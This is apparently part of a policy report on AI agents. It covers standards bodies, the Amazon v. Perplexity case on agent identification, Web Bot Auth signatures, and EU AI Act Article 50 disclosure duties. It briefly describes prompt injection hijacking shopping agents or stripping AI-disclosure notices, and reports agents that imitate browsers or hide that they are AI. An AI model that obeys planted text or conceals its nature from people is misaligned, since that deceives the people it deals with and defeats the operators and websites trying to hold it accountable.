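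### Do such standards entrench large firms?

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $50,000 assessment would take 5 percent of annual revenue at a start-up that earns $1 million, but only 0.005 percent at a company that earns $1 billion. PCI DSS reduces this burden by letting small shops assess themselves. Many small shops also avoid most of the requirements by sending customers to a payment company's page, so card numbers never reach the shop's computers. This is probably safer, but it makes small shops depend on a few large payment companies.

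Large firms can also gain from the wording. The W3C's final definition limits tracking to activity across different "contexts", and everything that one company controls can count as a single context. A company that owned a search engine, a video site and a map service could therefore follow a user across all three without meeting the definition, while an independent advertising firm that followed the same user across three websites owned by other companies would meet it.

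Both cases also raise the question of who writes the rules. The W3C charged organisations for membership but admitted seven outside experts for free. Privacy advocates attended dozens of meetings unpaid, while company lawyers attended as part of their jobs. At the PCI council, shops can comment on drafts and elect advisers, but the card companies founded it and shops bear most of the cost.

The lack of a common standard can be just as hard on small firms. Before 2004 a shop had to meet several card companies' separate security rules, and today a start-up with a shopping agent may have to negotiate with every large website separately. A single certificate that all the websites accepted would help the start-up, provided that the test was cheap and the requirements grew with the risk. An agent that only compares hotel prices needs a less strict audit than one that can move money out of a bank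 account.

### Who is writing rules for agents

Five organisations are prominent in this work, and none of them can fine a developer or keep its agent off the web.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that computers use to communicate over the internet. In 2025 it set up two relevant working groups. One, called Web Bot Auth, is working on how automated visitors can prove their identity to websites. The other is working on how websites can state whether AI developers may use their content. Both have published drafts, which nobody is required to follow. The second group's task resembles that of Do Not Track, except that the website now states the preference and an AI company decides whether to respect it. An IETF protocol usually becomes unavoidable when enough large services refuse to connect without it.

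The W3C hosts discussion groups on agent protocols and on WebMCP, a proposal from engineers at Google and Microsoft. WebMCP would let a web page offer an agent a list of functions, such as searching for flights, so that the agent does not have to guess which buttons to press. Drafts from these groups are not W3C standards, and even a finished standard would be voluntary. GPC is also a W3C project, and Zimmeck lists its use by agents as a question for the future. The old dispute over defaults could easily return, because someone must decide whether an agent sends the signal for a user who has never mentioned privacy.

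The Linux Foundation created the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to look after several projects that AI companies had started separately. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic designed to connect models to tools and data. MCP's specification calls for users to consent to what an agent does with their data, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. The foundation could gain some power through its trademarks. Another part of the Linux Foundation already lets suppliers call a product "Certified Kubernetes" only if it passes a public set of tests. A similar label for agents would show buyers which products had passed, though a developer could sell an agent without it.

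OWASP, the security non-profit, published a list of the ten main risks of agents in December 2025. The list doesn't include a test for compliance, and OWASP has no members it could expel for ignoring it. But other organisations can make OWASP's advice binding. Early versions of PCI DSS required shops to follow OWASP's guidelines when writing web applications, and shops' contracts with their acquirers obliged them to comply.

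NIST, the US standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 through CAISI, its centre for AI standards. It has also asked for comments on how to secure agents and how an agent should prove its identity and permissions. Because NIST is not a regulator, its guidance is voluntary unless a law or a government contract requires it. A developer that wants to sell agents to federal agencies could therefore have a strong reason to comply.

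Definitions are therefore making the most progress, and some rules will be hard to test. An assessor can check whether an agent identifies itself, keeps a log or waits for approval before paying. Resistance to prompt injection is harder to certify, because a model's score can get worse within months as testers add new attacks. A certificate could soon be out of date, as a PCI certificate can be by the time of a theft.

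Standards for AI agents most lack an equivalent of the acquirer, a party with a contract to enforce and something valuable to withhold. Card companies could play this part for agents that make payments, and corporate customers could refuse to buy agents without a certificate. Large websites have the most direct control and could turn away agents that do not identify themselves. But a shop could also use that control to exclude well-behaved agents that compete with its own.

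## Amazon v. Perplexity: how an agent identifies itself to a website

A website can turn an agent away only if it can recognise one. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon complained that the assistant looked like a person using Google's Chrome browser, and sued Perplexity in November 2025. The case led to the first federal appeals court ruling on how American hacking law applies to AI agents (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). The ruling did not settle whether an agent has to tell a website what it is.

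### Whose permission counts

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to give the assistant its own user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to each website. Amazon could have used that string to detect and block the assistant.

Amazon sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter at the end of October 2025 and sued on 4 November. It accused Perplexity of committing computer fraud and breaking Amazon's terms of service by failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025)).

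Amazon argues that a website's owner should decide what software may enter its customers' accounts. In a later court filing, quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026), it called agents "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive" and said website owners are best placed to guard against them. Prompt injection makes this argument stronger for agents than for ordinary software. If hidden text in a product review took over a shopping agent that looked like Chrome, Amazon would see only a logged-in customer placing strange orders and would not know which developer to warn.

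Perplexity replied that customers have permission to use their own accounts and may choose their own tools. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a shopper's address at checkout. "The only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users", it said (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising revenue, which was about $68.6 billion in 2025. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Perplexity's remark that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the advertisements.

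Perplexity's argument shows that a customer may use an agent, but not that the agent may present itself as Chrome. Someone who sends an assistant to collect a parcel can't tell the assistant to give a false name. However, Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself so that Amazon could keep it out, and a right to use an identified agent is of little use if the shop refuses all agents. Much of the dispute about identification is therefore about whether a shop may refuse agents.

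### What the courts decided

Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, on 9 March 2026. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the injunction barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had obtained. The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company was held liable for using Facebook accounts with their owners' permission but against Facebook's wishes. The injunction never took effect because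 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it a week later.

At the hearing in June, the judges struggled to find the right comparison. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report on Stockopedia. On 4 August the three judges cancelled the injunction. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out their reasoning:

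1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. That word covers people and companies, and the assistant is a tool.
2. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and the user's browser requests the pages from Amazon.
3. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.
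4. The person who accesses Amazon's computers is therefore the user. Sending instructions to a user's browser does not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because the judges in that case had focused on permission and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's servers. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Comet's shopping counted as hacking, Comet's users might be criminals too. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason as the federal one.

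The judges limited the decision to the facts before them. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", they wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the assistant does, and they said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

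The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, called the result right "as both a legal and technical matter" (EFF). But it means that two agents buying the same lamp for the same customer could have different legal positions because one opens the page on the customer's laptop and the other on its developer's server. This gives developers a reason to run agents on users' computers, where websites will find them hardest to recognise.

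The ruling may leave users worse off in one respect. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's article, asks what happens to users if Perplexity is not responsible. Amazon could in theory sue its own customers, though it would probably rather close their accounts. Goldman also worries that websites will write more contracts restricting access and that people will unknowingly break them.

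### From hacking law to contract

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The case then went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. An error about how Comet connects to Amazon would matter a great deal because the August ruling depends on that design.

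An earlier case suggests that contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ Labs, a data company, had not broken the CFAA by collecting public information from LinkedIn. The trial court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon's claim may be harder because, although its customers have clearly agreed to its terms, it is less clear that Perplexity has.

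Since March 2026, Amazon's agreement with the merchants who sell through its store has also required their automated agents to identify themselves at all times and to stop if Amazon asks. For shoppers' agents, Amazon relies on its Conditions of Use. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, with a notice telling customers that an unauthorised agent violated those conditions.

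Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would visit the store, that the agent does not identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to save customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see people's passwords. An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

Amazon evidently detected Muse even though it didn't identify itself, so a large company can sometimes block such an agent. But Amazon had argued in the Perplexity case that filtering out Comet's traffic required building new detection systems. A small shop could not afford such systems, and might have to choose between admitting every agent and annoying human customers with tests for bots.

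### Why robots.txt and user-agent strings fail

For about thirty years, websites have used a text file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. A site lists each visitor by name and states what that visitor may fetch. Nothing enforces these rules, so visitors can ignore them. Amazon has used the file to ask rivals' AI bots to stay out, while Walmart and eBay had not done so when Digiday reported on this.

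A robots.txt file also works only for visitors whose user-agent name is known. Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon had no such name to list for Muse.

Developers also disagree about whether robots.txt applies to agents. It was designed for crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for search engines or AI training. Google treats a visit by its agent as the user's own visit, like typing an address into Chrome, and says that such visits "generally ignore robots.txt rules". Claude follows robots.txt when it fetches pages for a user under the name Claude-User, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*. Google's view, which is close to the court's view of Comet, is reasonable for a single page that a user asked for, but less so for an agent that opens 300 product pages to answer one question.

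A user-agent string names the software visiting a website, but the visitor writes it. A scraper, a program that copies pages in bulk, can claim to be Chrome or Google's search crawler, and can just as easily copy an honest developer's string. Websites can compare the visitor's internet address with a list the developer publishes. This works for agents on the developer's own servers but not for an agent on a user's laptop, which connects from the user's home or office address. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, compares the user-agent string to a person in a costume shouting "I'm a cop!", and argues that agents should carry a badge that websites can check.

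### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for such a badge. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret number can make but anyone can check.

1. The operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory at a standard location on its own website.
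3. Before the agent sends a request, its software gathers the details it will sign. These include the name of the site it is visiting, the location of the directory, a label for the key, and the times when the signature was made and will expire. The software signs them with the private key and attaches the result to the request.
4. The website, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key. It reconstructs the signed details from the request it received and checks the signature against them. It also checks that the signature has not expired.
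5. The website decides whether to admit the agent, limit it or refuse it. The standard doesn't tell it which to choose.

Suppose an invented company called Errandly runs a shopping agent, and a customer sends it to a shop called Lampshop. Errandly signs these details:

| Signed detail | Value |
|---|---|
| Site | Lampshop |
| Key directory | Errandly |
| Key label | K7 |
| Made at | 12:00:00 |
| Expires at | 12:01:00 |
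| Purpose | Web Bot Auth |

Call the whole set of details *m*. Errandly computes a signature *s*, and Lampshop checks it:

*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) = true or false

A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows how this is possible. Software first reduces *m* to a hash, say the number 12. Errandly's private key is 27, and its public key is the pair 3 and 55. To sign, Errandly raises the hash to the power of 27 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 55:

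*s* = 12^27 mod 55 = 23

Lampshop raises the signature to the power of 3 and again keeps the remainder:

23³ mod 55 = 12,167 mod 55 = 12

This matches the hash that Lampshop calculates itself, so the signature is valid. Suppose a scraper copies the signature into a request to a different shop. The site's name is different, so the hash is too, perhaps 31. The signature still gives 12, so the second shop rejects the request. With numbers this small, the scraper could find a signature for 31 by trial and error, but real keys use numbers far too large for that. Web Bot Auth's drafts mostly use a different method, Ed25519, but the private key is still used to sign and the public key to check the signature.

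A thief who copied the signature could still reuse it at Lampshop until 12:01. Errandly can prevent this by adding a single-use number, which Lampshop has to store for a minute. In the example, Errandly signs the site's name but not the page or the contents of the order, so Lampshop could not tell from the signature if somebody changed the order on the way. The encryption that websites already use makes such tampering difficult.

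### What a valid signature proves

Lampshop now knows that whoever controls Errandly's private key signed a request meant for Lampshop within the last minute. If it has dealt with Errandly before, it can use that experience to decide what to allow. It might let the agent browse at up to one page a second but ask the customer to complete the payment themselves. If the agent misbehaves, Lampshop knows which company to contact.

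The signature doesn't show that the agent is safe. If hidden text in a product review causes Errandly's agent to order forty lamps, the agent's software will sign that request as it signed the others. A criminal can also register a website, publish a key and sign every request correctly. A signature mainly helps a website recognise an operator it has dealt with before, and doesn't show whether a new one deserves trust.

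It also does not show that the customer agreed to the purchase. Payment mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised, serve that purpose. It does not notify anyone the agent deals with either, a duty that Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers separately.

Srinivasan sees legal value in signatures. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court asked whether a defendant had got past a gate or merely broken a written policy. A website that requires a valid signature has a gate, and its records will show whether an agent presented a genuine signature, forged one or bypassed the check. Srinivasan wrote this in January 2026, before the appeals court decided that it is Comet's users who access Amazon. A signature requirement would help prove that Amazon had refused permission, but a court would still ask who had accessed the site.

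Web Bot Auth is also technically difficult to use in Comet because it suits agents that run on an operator's servers, where the private key can stay secret. If Perplexity put the same private key in every copy of its browser, someone would extract it. Signing each request on Perplexity's own servers would slow browsing down, and giving each copy its own key could make individual users easier to track. The browser would also have to separate the assistant's clicks from the user's when they take turns on the same page.

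### Who identifies their agents

On 20 March 2026, Google added Google-Agent to its public list of automated visitors. The name covers AI systems that run on Google's servers and browse for a user, starting with Project Mariner, an experimental browsing agent. Google-Agent has its own user-agent string and a published list of internet addresses, and Google is experimenting with Web Bot Auth signatures for it. Search Engine Journal expects Google to bring the "critical mass" that Web Bot Auth needs, but that seems early to say while Google is still experimenting.

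Akamai and Cloudflare, two companies that deliver and filter traffic for many websites, support Web Bot Auth. Amazon also supports it in an agent browser that it offers to developers. OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard already sign agent traffic with HTTP Message Signatures, the format underlying Web Bot Auth, according to Srinivasan.

The IETF finished HTTP Message Signatures in 2024. Web Bot Auth, which specifies how agents should use these signatures and where operators publish their keys, is still a draft, so companies that adopt it now may have to change their software later.

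The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents that academic researchers published in February 2026, found that 21 had no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were AI. Some agents imitated an ordinary browser. Some of the 21 may identify themselves even though their developers haven't documented it, but website owners still have no documentation to help them recognise the agent. The survey predates Google-Agent and Muse.

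### Objections to identification

Developers mainly fear that websites will use identification to block competitors. The fear is realistic, because Amazon sells advertising on its own pages and has blocked dozens of outside agents. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), Perplexity warned in its appeal that platforms could use criminal law to shut out competing technology that their users had chosen to install.

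Supporters of identification can reply that it gives websites an option other than admitting everything or blocking everything. A shop that trusts Errandly could let its agent in while keeping scrapers out. Shops that want the sales have a reason to do this, but a dominant shop that earns money from advertising may not. Srinivasan therefore wants competition authorities to examine how platforms use these tools. That seems a better remedy than letting agents hide, because concealment also protects scrapers and hijacked agents. But competition cases take years, and a start-up excluded from the largest shop may not last that long.

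A second objection is that companies that filter traffic will probably end up deciding which agents can reach much of the web. Web Bot Auth needs no central authority, because any operator can publish a key on its own website, but a lamp shop will not research hundreds of operators. It will probably use a list of trusted agents from a company such as Cloudflare. Srinivasan warns of a "cartel" if only agents approved by a few identity providers can get in.

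The pressure on unlisted agents will grow as more developers sign. Suppose a website receives 10,000 automated visits a day, 6,000 from honest agents and 4,000 from scrapers.

| | Nobody signs | 90 percent of honest agents sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned honest visits | 6,000 | 600 |
| Unsigned scraper visits | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Scrapers' share of unsigned visits | 40 percent | 87 percent |

If no agents sign, a site that blocks all unsigned automated visits loses 6,000 visits from honest agents. Once most honest agents sign, it loses only 600, so blocking becomes much more attractive. Signing can then become compulsory in practice without a law. This would solve part of the problem that ruined Do Not Track, because websites would have their own reason to enforce the standard. But the 600 visits would come disproportionately from hobbyists and small companies. Srinivasan proposes simple registration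 and exemptions for them, though scrapers could also use an exemption that requires no signature.

The calculation assumes that a website can tell automated visits from human ones. Websites can't do this reliably for agents like Comet, so a rule based on signatures would catch server-based agents first and might push developers towards local ones.

Some users also worry about losing their anonymity. A Web Bot Auth signature normally identifies the operator and not the user, so if Errandly has two million customers who share its key, Lampshop learns only that the visitor is one of them. But if a programmer runs a personal agent with their own key, every website that sees the key can recognise the same person. Srinivasan also describes systems that give each agent or user a lasting identity through a digital wallet, which lets an agent build a reputation over thousands of transactions. Websites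 could use the same record to track a user across the web.

The loss of anonymity is small for someone logged in to Amazon, which already knows who they are. It matters more when someone reads news or looks up a medical condition without an account. Websites could ask for only the operator's signature when an agent browses, and for proof of the user's permission when it pays, but the standard cannot stop them from demanding more.

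### TechNet asks the government to convene the parties

On 27 July 2026, a week before the appeals court's ruling, the technology industry group TechNet (2026) wrote to the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It asked the department to hold a workshop through NIST, with the White House's science office, on how agents should identify themselves and describe what they are doing. AI developers, web publishers and the companies that filter traffic would attend. Their conclusions would build on NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and inform the work of the IETF, the W3C and other standards bodies.

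TechNet's letter presents the matter as urgent because some filtering companies have begun to classify agents by their own rules and block them by default. If each company set different requirements, an agent's developer would have to meet them all, as shops once had to do with several card companies. TechNet asks the government to urge companies not to adopt conflicting approaches while a common one is being developed.

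TechNet also warns in the letter that users may leave American products that identify themselves for ones that get around websites' blocks. It wants standards that do not disadvantage developers who identify their agents. TechNet presents the loss of users as a threat to American AI, but Comet is an American product, so the same incentive exists among American companies.

The request has two weaknesses. TechNet names no consumer or privacy groups among the participants, although users' anonymity and choice of tools are at stake. Delaying new rules could also suit developers whose agents access websites unrecognised, since they could continue doing so during the talks. The advertising industry lost nothing from similar delays over Do Not Track. The letter doesn't propose a deadline, which would reduce that risk.

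A workshop could probably make progress on a standard format for identifying agents, because few companies benefit from having several formats. Participants would find it much harder to agree on when a website may refuse an agent that has identified itself honestly, because Amazon wants shops to be free to refuse any agent, while Perplexity wants customers to be able to use whichever one they like.

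## Article 50 of the EU AI Act: telling people they are dealing with an AI

A website can use a digital signature to check which company runs an agent, but a person answering a restaurant's telephone can't. Agents can book tables, write emails and bargain with strangers, who may not realise they are dealing with software. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required the companies that supply such systems to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

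### The duty in Article 50(1)

The AI Act is the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Article 50(1) requires providers to design any AI system meant to interact directly with people so that those people are told they are interacting with an AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The current text appears in the European Commission's *Article 50*.

A provider is a company or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. It can be based anywhere, and the system can be free. If a hotel buys a chatbot for its guests, the duty falls on the chatbot's supplier, but a hotel that builds its own chatbot is the provider. Organisations that only use an AI system, which the Act calls deployers, don't have this duty, though they have others under Article 50, such as labelling deepfakes.

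Providers can leave out the notice when it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) limit this exception to cases where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt about it. The exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not a public helpdesk chatbot whose replies could pass for a person's. Systems that the law authorises for investigating crime are also exempt.

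The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office is responsible when one company supplies both the system and the model it runs on, or when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. Agents already on the market had to comply from the day the rules took effect. The only grace period, which ended on 2 December, was for a separate duty to mark AI-generated content.

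Zeeg, a company that sells telephone bots, published the product notice *AI agents now disclose themselves at call start* (2026) the day after the duty took effect. Zeeg's new agents come with a welcome message telling callers that they are speaking with an AI. The business that buys the agent can edit the message, and so could presumably delete the disclosure. Under the guidelines, the provider is responsible for keeping people informed throughout the system's life, whoever uses it, so Zeeg might be responsible if a customer deletes the disclosure.

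### What the Commission expects of agents

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. National regulators will probably still start from the guidelines. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, has already published an explanation of the duty that covers agents.

The Commission wants an agent to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting, so that people know who is accountable for what it does. The wording of Article 50(1) covers only the first disclosure, so a provider whose agent kept its user's identity private could argue in court that it had complied with the law.

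Providers often can't predict whom an agent will interact with. The Commission therefore wants them to build agents that identify themselves wherever they are reasonably likely to encounter a person, "at the architecture level" as well as through instructions. Prompt injection is a good reason to do both, because hidden text in a web page might make the model drop a notice that depends only on instructions. Ordinary software can add a fixed notice to the first message of every conversation, whatever the model writes.

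Providers can choose the wording and format, but a line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is an invisible mark in the text or a vague word such as "assistant". One prominent notice will usually do, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or long conversations with children. An agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks.

### Why the code of practice leaves this duty out

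By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed a code of practice on Article 50, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The code does not cover whether AI agents identify themselves, so signing it does not commit the companies to making their agents do so.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* has two sections. One covers the machine-readable marks that providers must put in AI-generated images, sound, video and text. The other covers the visible labels that deployers must put on deepfakes and on some published articles. Neither covers telling people they are dealing with an AI, because Article 50(7) provides only for codes on detecting, marking and labelling content. The omission is therefore not evidence that the industry refused to commit itself.

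Deployers can use an optional EU icon to label a deepfake, but there is no standard sentence for an agent to say on the telephone, so each provider has to write its own. The Commission could have imposed common rules in place of the content code if the code had proved inadequate, but Article 50(7) gives it no such power over the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

### Four conversations

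Suppose Errandly, the invented company whose agent shopped for lamps, starts offering help with other errands in the EU. Its customers are private individuals, so they have no duties of their own under Article 50.

When a customer asks the agent to book a table and it phones the restaurant, Errandly has to make sure that the waiter who answers learns at the start of the call that the caller is an AI. A distinctive tone alone would not be enough. If the waiter hands the phone to the manager, the agent should repeat the notice, because this is the manager's first interaction with it. The Commission also wants the agent to disclose whom it is calling for, but does not specify whether "a customer" is enough. This hardly matters for a booking, which needs a name anyway, but it would matter if the agent were asking a clinic about its prices.

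The customer then has the agent email a landlord about a broken boiler, from the customer's address and under the customer's name. If the agent writes and sends the message itself, Errandly has to make sure the landlord knows they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines give the example of an AI label at the top of the email. If the customer reads, checks and sends the draft, Article 50(1) does not apply, because the customer is the one corresponding with the landlord.

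The rule is less clear when a customer approves twenty drafts with one click. The Commission exempts AI replies that people have "properly reviewed" and sent. It says the mere possibility of human review is not enough, but it doesn't say how carefully someone has to read. For published articles, which come under another part of Article 50, the Commission considers a spelling check too superficial, and an authority might apply the same standard to email. It is also unclear whether a single email counts as an interaction if the agent never sees the reply.

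Next, the agent bargains for a used bicycle in a marketplace's chat. The guidelines list negotiation among the tasks that bring an agent under the duty, so the agent's first message should tell the seller that it is an AI. Errandly is responsible for this, and the marketplace is responsible only if it supplies the agent. If the customer began the chat and handed it over halfway, the agent should tell the seller when it takes over. Buyers in such chats often use nicknames, and the guidelines leave open whether a nickname is enough to show whom the agent acts for. The guidelines do not require the agent to reveal its instructions, such as the highest price it may pay.

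Finally, the seller may use an agent too. Messages exchanged only between AI systems and not meant to reach a person fall outside Article 50(1), so neither agent has to tell the other that it is an AI. But Errandly's agent usually can't tell whether it is dealing with a person or a program, so it should give the notice anyway. The Commission also wants each agent to identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as approving the purchase, including when it has relied on another AI's output. The wording does not settle whether the agent must tell its user that the other side was an AI.

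### California's bot laws and the US telephone rules

California has had a bot law since 2019. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale, among other things, according to the legislature's summary in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). Whoever enforces it has to show an intent to deceive, and the agent's failure to disclose that it was an AI in the bicycle chat might not prove that intent. An EU provider that forgot the notice would be breaking the law anyway. The Californian law would not cover the restaurant call, because it applies only to online communication.

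A second California law, AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, regardless of intent. They may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is an AI if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The EU, by contrast, requires providers to give notice unless it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI.

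AB 1609 applies to the business that uses the chatbot, not the chatbot's supplier, and only to bots that serve the business's own customers. It would not cover any of Errandly's four conversations. It goes further than Article 50 in one respect. If a customer asks for a person, the business must try to connect them to one within 15 minutes or offer an appointment. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

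The US rules on telephone calls depend on consent. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under a 1991 law against unwanted automated calls. A company generally needs people's permission before its AI calls them, as Aissist, which sells AI for customer service, tells its clients. The consent rule requires this permission even if the call opens with a notice that the caller is an AI, and it does not stop a company that has permission from using an agent that sounds human.

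The consent rule suits sales calls better than errands such as booking a table. A restaurant has probably never agreed to receive calls from an AI, although publishing a number for bookings might count as permission. The rule mainly protects mobile and home telephones, so a call to the restaurant's business line may not need permission. In that case, the rule wouldn't help the waiter find out whether the caller was an AI.

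### What happens to sales

*Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) tested chatbot disclosure in real sales calls, before today's language models existed. The trial randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to calls from a chatbot or a human worker. According to *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a later paper on AI sales agents, the calls offered loan renewals and the trial had six conditions.

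Chatbots that did not disclose that they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7 percent, according to the journal version, *Frontiers* (2019). Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss, but Article 50 requires the notice by the first interaction.

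A newer trial found a much smaller effect. In Xu, Dai and Yan's *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (2026), a voice chatbot called 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform, and disclosure reduced their response rate by about 11 percent. Answering an offer of work is a smaller decision than renewing a loan, and drivers have their own reasons to respond, so this result does not show that people have grown more tolerant since 2019.

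### What happens to persuasion

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a notice modelled on Article 50(1) in the last week of July, just before the duty took effect. In the study, 1,500 British adults chatted with an AI that argued for one of 60 policies, and rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after. Everyone used the same chatbot, but the notice varied.

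| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label alone made no meaningful difference, although 97.8 percent of those who saw it remembered it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that it gave people no new information, since 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. In the group without a label, 29.5 percent wrongly remembered seeing one. The fuller notice did give new information, because it quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its attempt to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues (2025), in which conversations with an AI were about as persuasive when people believed they were talking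 to a human.

Shopping may work in a similar way. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot steered shoppers towards certain products, sometimes with labels like those that online shops put on advertisements. When the researchers explained the manipulation at the end, sales fell by 5.0 percentage points among people who had seen explicit labels and by almost the same amount among people who had seen none. Shoppers had apparently learned little from the labels.

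The results from the sales calls and the chat experiments seem to conflict, perhaps because a notice matters mainly when it surprises people. People expect an AI in a chat window but still tend to expect a person on the telephone. A radio presenter in Brisbane talked for several minutes with "Daniel", an AI that sells property, before realising what it was, according to the ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026). If this explanation is right, the notice will have the most effect in Errandly's telephone call and email, and the least in chats where people already assume they are dealing with a bot.

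### What lost sales mean for voluntary promises

A company that expects to lose four-fifths of its sales by disclosing that its agent is an AI will not keep a voluntary commitment to do so for long. Other voluntary standards have failed when complying cost companies much less. When the law requires disclosure, the decision depends on how likely a fine is. For example, a lender with a turnover of €400 million might make €10 million a year in profit from a calling agent that it built itself and that doesn't disclose it is an AI. The maximum fine would be €15 million.

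If disclosure cuts profit by 80 percent, as the 2019 trial would suggest, the lender saves €8 million a year by staying silent. Silence then pays unless the chance of the maximum fine in a given year is above

8 ÷ 15 = 53 percent.

If disclosure costs only 11 percent, the lender saves €1.1 million by not disclosing, and a 7 percent chance of the maximum fine is enough to deter it. These assumptions favour the regulator, since an authority may well impose a smaller fine.

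A disclosure rule that binds every lender removes only part of the temptation to pass a bot off as human. It keeps lenders from losing customers to competitors that hide their bots, but customers who dislike talking to machines may not buy from any lender. Each lender therefore still gains by breaking the rule, even when all the others obey it, so enforcement matters more here than for a standard whose main drawback is losing customers to rivals.

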